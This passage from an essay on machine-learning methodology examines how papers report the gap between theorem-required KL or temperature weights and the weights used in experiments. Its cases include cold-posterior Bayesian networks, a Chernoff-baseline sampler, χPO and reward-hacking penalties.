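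Comparing this gain with the standard deviation slightly understates the problem, because random variation averages out over repeated runs and this gain doesn't. It matters most when the differences between weights are small. The improvement of several points from cooling an image network trained with augmented data is far larger than the gains on CIFAR-10, but an advantage of a tenth of a point could come entirely from the choice of test set. A fair comparison also tunes the other settings in the same way for the theorem's weight as for the alternatives.

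The study varied settings such as the learning rate and the random seed, but no KL weights. The closest was weight decay, which penalises large parameters much as a normal prior does. The study also drew its configurations at random, whereas people who tune by hand look at each result before choosing the next setting. Fregonara and colleagues warn that tuning by hand could inflate scores more than random draws do. It also makes M hard to count, because M should include every setting the person might have tried if the results had been different. New data avoid this problem. If someone tests the final model once on 10,000 fresh examples, after all tuning is finished, the margin at ε = 0.05 is 1.2 percentage points, however many weights they tried.

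## How often papers say that the weight departs from the theory

Readers can allow for a tuned weight only if they know about it. To correct for a search, they need to know how many weights the researchers tried. To judge whether a theorem still applies, they need both the weight it requires and the weight used in the experiments, and papers don't always give both. Wenzel and colleagues found several examples in the literature on Bayesian neural networks.

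### Eight tempered networks

Wenzel and colleagues list eight papers that used a weight other than one. Four draw networks from a posterior at temperature T, and the other four put a weight on the KL term of a variational bound. The last column of the table gives the cause of the departure where Wenzel and colleagues report one.

| Paper | Weight | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Li and others (2016) | T = 1/√n, for n training examples | A mistake in the code |
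| Leimkuhler and others (2019) | T below 1/1,000 | – |
| Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) | T = 1/5 | Counting the data five times to allow for augmentation |
| Zhang and others (2020) | T = 1/√50,000 | Accidental, with a study of tempering added in a revision |
| Zhang and others (2018) | KL weight of 1/2 or 1/10 | – |
| Bae and others (2018) | Tuned KL weight, value not given | – |
| Osawa and others (2019) | KL weight of 1/5 or 1/10 | Counting the data five or ten times to allow for augmentation |
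| Ashukha and others (2020) | KL weight from 1/100,000 to 1/1,000 | – |

In the four cases with a known cause, two teams tempered by accident and two did so to account for the flipped and shifted copies of their training images. None of them chose the weight by searching for the best predictions, so the list is weaker evidence of deliberate tuning than its length suggests. The accidents may still reflect the benefits of a cold posterior, because someone would probably have looked for a mistake that lowered accuracy.

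A wrong constant in the code can easily temper a posterior without anyone noticing. The noise in Langevin dynamics has a standard deviation proportional to √T, so if the constant makes the noise 15 times too small, the sampler runs at T = 1/225 and gives no error message. Measuring the kinetic temperature, as Wenzel and colleagues did to test their own sampler, would reveal the mistake, because the result would be near 1/225 instead of 1.

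Code can depart from the theory in places other than the temperature. Li and others derived a correction that a sampler needs if it rescales its steps based on the current parameters. Wenzel and colleagues note that people leave this correction out because it takes too much computation. Without it, a sampler doesn't draw from exactly the right posterior, even at T = 1.

The list contains only papers that tempered, so it can't show what share of the field did so. It also doesn't record what each team told its readers, although there are some hints. Bae and others did not specify their weight, and Wenzel and colleagues learned the reason for Heek and Kalchbrenner's temperature by contacting them. Baldock and Marzari (2019) and Zhang and others (2020, in an appendix) had already published plots similar to the one that made the cold posterior effect famous.

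### Five papers with a theory of their own

Some researchers test an objective or method at settings that its derivation doesn't support or doesn't determine. When they did the derivation themselves, they are well placed to notice the gap. For example, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for sampling from the best KL-regularised policy in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*. The table compares what they write about their setting with what four other teams write about theirs.

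| Paper | Theory | Experiments | What the researchers write | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhow and colleagues | λ of at least 2 | λ of at least 1 | "we enforce only that λ ≥ 1" | Appendix |
| Huang and colleagues (χPO) | Any positive β, with the best value unknown | 0.05 and 0.005 | It is "unclear how to select" the best β from data | Main text and footnote |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | λ = σ√(1 − r²) | The best of several values from σ downwards | The theorem "suggests setting" λ by this formula | Main text |
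| Braun and colleagues | A count of bits | Freely chosen weights | The trained loss is "a proxy for this idealized loss" | Appendix |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | No particular weights | Trial and error | A recipe for choosing the weights | Appendix |

All five teams tell readers something about the gap. Only one says explicitly that its experiments relax a condition of its theorem, and only Huang and colleagues explain what goes wrong when the weight is badly chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues report the theorem's weight and the range they tested, but they don't explain in their main text what is lost when the weight is smaller than the theorem's. Bushnaq and colleagues claim no guarantee that depends on the weights, so they have no departure to report. None of the five teams mentions the weights in its abstract.

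Five papers are too few to estimate a rate for the field, and these five are probably more open than most about departing from the theory. Researchers who have proved that λ must be at least 2 are likely to notice when their code allows 1, while those who borrow an objective have less reason to check. Lu and colleagues, for example, dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models and cited common practice as their reason.

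### A sentence in an appendix

Madhow and colleagues' method generates an output in many steps. At each step, it takes a candidate from the pretrained model and accepts it with a probability that rises with the candidate's predicted reward. A learned baseline sets how strict this test is at each step, so the method rejects far fewer candidates than it would with one fixed standard.

Their λ is not a weight on the KL term. It is the exponent in a Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for the probability of extreme values, and its role is similar to that of γ in a PAC-Bayes bound. The user chooses a number δ, and the baseline must be high enough that a candidate's predicted reward exceeds it at most a fraction δ of the time. Candidates above the baseline cause errors because the sampler can't accept them with a probability greater than 1. The theorem limits the total variation distance between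 one step of the sampler and the corresponding exact step to at most

2 · K · δ^(1 − 2/λ) / (1 − c)²

where K is at least 1 and grows with the spread of the predicted rewards around the baseline, and c, between 0 and 1, limits how often candidates exceed the baseline in the worst state. The smallest value this bound can take is therefore 2 · δ^(1 − 2/λ). At δ = 0.1, that gives:

| λ | Smallest possible bound on the error of one step |
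|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 20, if the formula still held |

A total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless at λ = 2, and the theorem doesn't apply below 2. In the experiments, a search chose λ from the range 1 to 12 for a simple two-dimensional problem, and from 1 to 6 for a language model that writes a short story. Whether a run kept its guarantee depends on the value the search chose.

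For the language model, the departure makes no difference to the guarantee. The main experiments use δ = 0.5, which makes the smallest possible bound 2^(2/λ). This is above 1 for every λ, so the theorem would have given no information about these runs even if the code had enforced λ ≥ 2. The errors at each step also add up, so a useful guarantee for a whole text would need a much smaller bound per step.

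In the same paragraph of the appendix, Madhow and colleagues also admit that they leave out an allowance the theory requires. The theory raises the baseline by this allowance because the baseline is estimated from limited data, and they set it to zero because such allowances are often loose in practice. They had no real choice here, because the formula for the allowance contains the factor exp(4BΛ), where B is the largest reward divided by the KL weight and Λ is the highest λ in the search. In the two-dimensional problem, with a reward of at most 1, a KL weight of 0.2 and Λ = 12, this factor is e²⁴⁰. The allowance comes to more than 10¹⁰⁰, and a sampler that used it would reject every candidate.

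This disclosure is a good model in that it gives the theory's value and the experiments' value side by side, so readers don't have to work out the gap from a formula and a table of settings. Its position is less helpful, because the main text recommends choosing λ above 2, and a reader who stops there would assume that the experiments used such a value. The sentence also doesn't explain what is lost by using the lower limit.

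Madhow and colleagues also tested their sampler by asking the language model for a story of exactly three sentences, beginning with A, B and C. They compared it with an exact but slow sampler that used the same predicted rewards. At a KL weight of 0.1, the exact sampler met all three requirements 83% of the time and used an average of 403 candidates per story, while theirs met them 82% of the time and used 51. These results support the method on that task independently of the theorem, although similar rewards don't prove that the two samplers write the same stories.

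They also tested the theorem's assumption that the baseline is rarely too low. They generated 50 texts, drew 20 candidates at every step, and counted how often fewer than half of the candidates fell below the baseline. This happened for one text in 50 at each of five steps, which adds about 0.10 to the bound on the total error. Such a measurement is more useful than just admitting that the assumption can fail, because it shows roughly how much the failure matters.

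### Promises at the front of a paper

A paper's strongest wording tends to be in its abstract and introduction, which more people read than the later sections. Laidlaw and colleagues list among their contributions a proof that their penalty "leads to a provable improvement in the unknown true reward function". Four sections later, they correctly explain that the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement and only makes it possible to avoid reward hacking.

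Laidlaw and colleagues also write in the introduction that the experiments validate the theory, although the experiments are a poor test of the theorem's weight. But they plot the true reward at every weight they tried, including λ = σ, so a reader can see how much true reward is lost in each environment by keeping the guarantee. They also say clearly that no theoretical guarantee exists for the usual KL penalty and that the theory offers less help in choosing its weight.

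Braun and colleagues use the phrase "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length" in their title and write in the summary that their approach optimises for a description of minimal length. In the main text they mention one of the substitutions in the trained loss, the one for rank, but readers learn only from the appendix that the algorithm no longer minimises the description length itself.

A year later, three of the same researchers worded the claim more carefully. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues write that training "encourages learning subcomponents that provide short, mechanistically faithful descriptions". This claim is only slightly weaker, and it stays true when someone changes the weights, because a loss can encourage short descriptions at many different weights, whereas minimising a length in bits requires particular ones. Part of their discussion is about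 which kind of description should be short.

### A theorem that covers every weight

Huang and colleagues avoid most of the problem because β appears explicitly in their bound for χPO. The theorem holds for any positive β, provided the policy class contains the target for that β. They discuss how to choose β right after the theorem.

Their experiments don't use the theorem to choose β. The main value, 0.05, is one that they describe as standard for DPO. The theorem's own default, for users who know nothing about the policy they want to match, is proportional to 1/√n. With its other factors, and up to a constant, it is

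β = V · e^(2R) · √(log(N/ε)/n)

where R is the largest reward and is at least 1, V is at least as large as R, N is the number of policies in the class, n is the number of comparisons, and ε is the probability that the guarantee fails.

By a rough estimate, this value is far too large to use for a language model. The model in the experiments has about a billion parameters. If each takes 16 bits, the class contains 2 to the power of 16 billion policies, and log N is about 11 billion. With 100,000 comparisons and R = V = 1, the default β is about 2,500, which is 50,000 times the 0.05 used in the experiments. A penalty that strong would leave the policy almost unchanged. Counting every possible setting of the parameters is crude, and a finer analysis might give a much smaller β, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times smaller to reach 0.05.

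The formula may still be useful for adjusting β. Under the theorem's schedule, β halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, whatever the constant is. Someone who has found a good β on a small dataset could use this to choose a starting point for a larger one. The experiments don't test this rule, since they vary β and the number of passes through the data but not the number of comparisons.

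The weight in the proof behind TRPO was also impractically large. In both cases, departing from the theorem's weight was reasonable because using it would have produced a useless model. Disclosing the departure therefore doesn't imply that the weight was a bad choice. It lets readers know that the good results don't come from the guarantee.

### Do readers already know?

A paper can often fairly omit that its weight departs from the theory, on the grounds that everyone in the field knows researchers tune their weights. Few people expect the β in a KL-regularised training run to come from a proof, and the formula for the best policy holds at every positive β. A paper that relies on nothing beyond that formula need only report the value of β and the range searched.

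The defence is much weaker when a theorem holds only for weights on one side of some value. A reader who knows that an autoencoder's KL weight was tuned, but not whether it ended up above or below 1, can't tell whether the objective is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Similarly, Bae and others don't specify their weight, so readers know that the posterior differs from the Bayesian one but not by how much.

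Common knowledge also doesn't help when the researchers themselves are unaware of the departure. This happened in two of the eight papers on Wenzel and colleagues' list, where the tempering came from the code. Anyone who read the equations would have assumed a temperature of 1. Publishing the code lets other people find the mistake. Reporting the temperature measured during sampling would be better still, because the researchers would probably find the mistake themselves.

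Disclosure can also help later research. Schulman, Levine and colleagues said openly that they had dropped the weight used in their proof, and Achiam, Held and colleagues later supplied part of the missing theory. In Bayesian deep learning, the list by Wenzel and colleagues helped turn a scattered practice into a research question.

Conferences already ask for this kind of information in general terms. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to tell authors to point out strong assumptions and say how robust their results are when those assumptions fail. It also promises that reviewers will not penalise honesty about limitations. In their completed checklist, Madhow and colleagues list the need for a reward prediction and the burden of training it as limitations, but not the relaxed condition on λ. A general question evidently doesn't prompt everyone to think of the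 weights. A more specific question might, such as one asking for the weight each theorem requires alongside the weight used in each experiment.

Even a complete answer to that question doesn't tell the reader how much the departure mattered. Where feasible, the most informative addition is a run at the theorem's weight, as Wenzel and colleagues did at T = 1 and Laidlaw and colleagues did at λ = σ. Madhow and colleagues could easily have done this too, by repeating their search with λ above 2 and showing whether the results changed. Training the baseline for the story-writing model, including the search for λ, takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for each KL weight.
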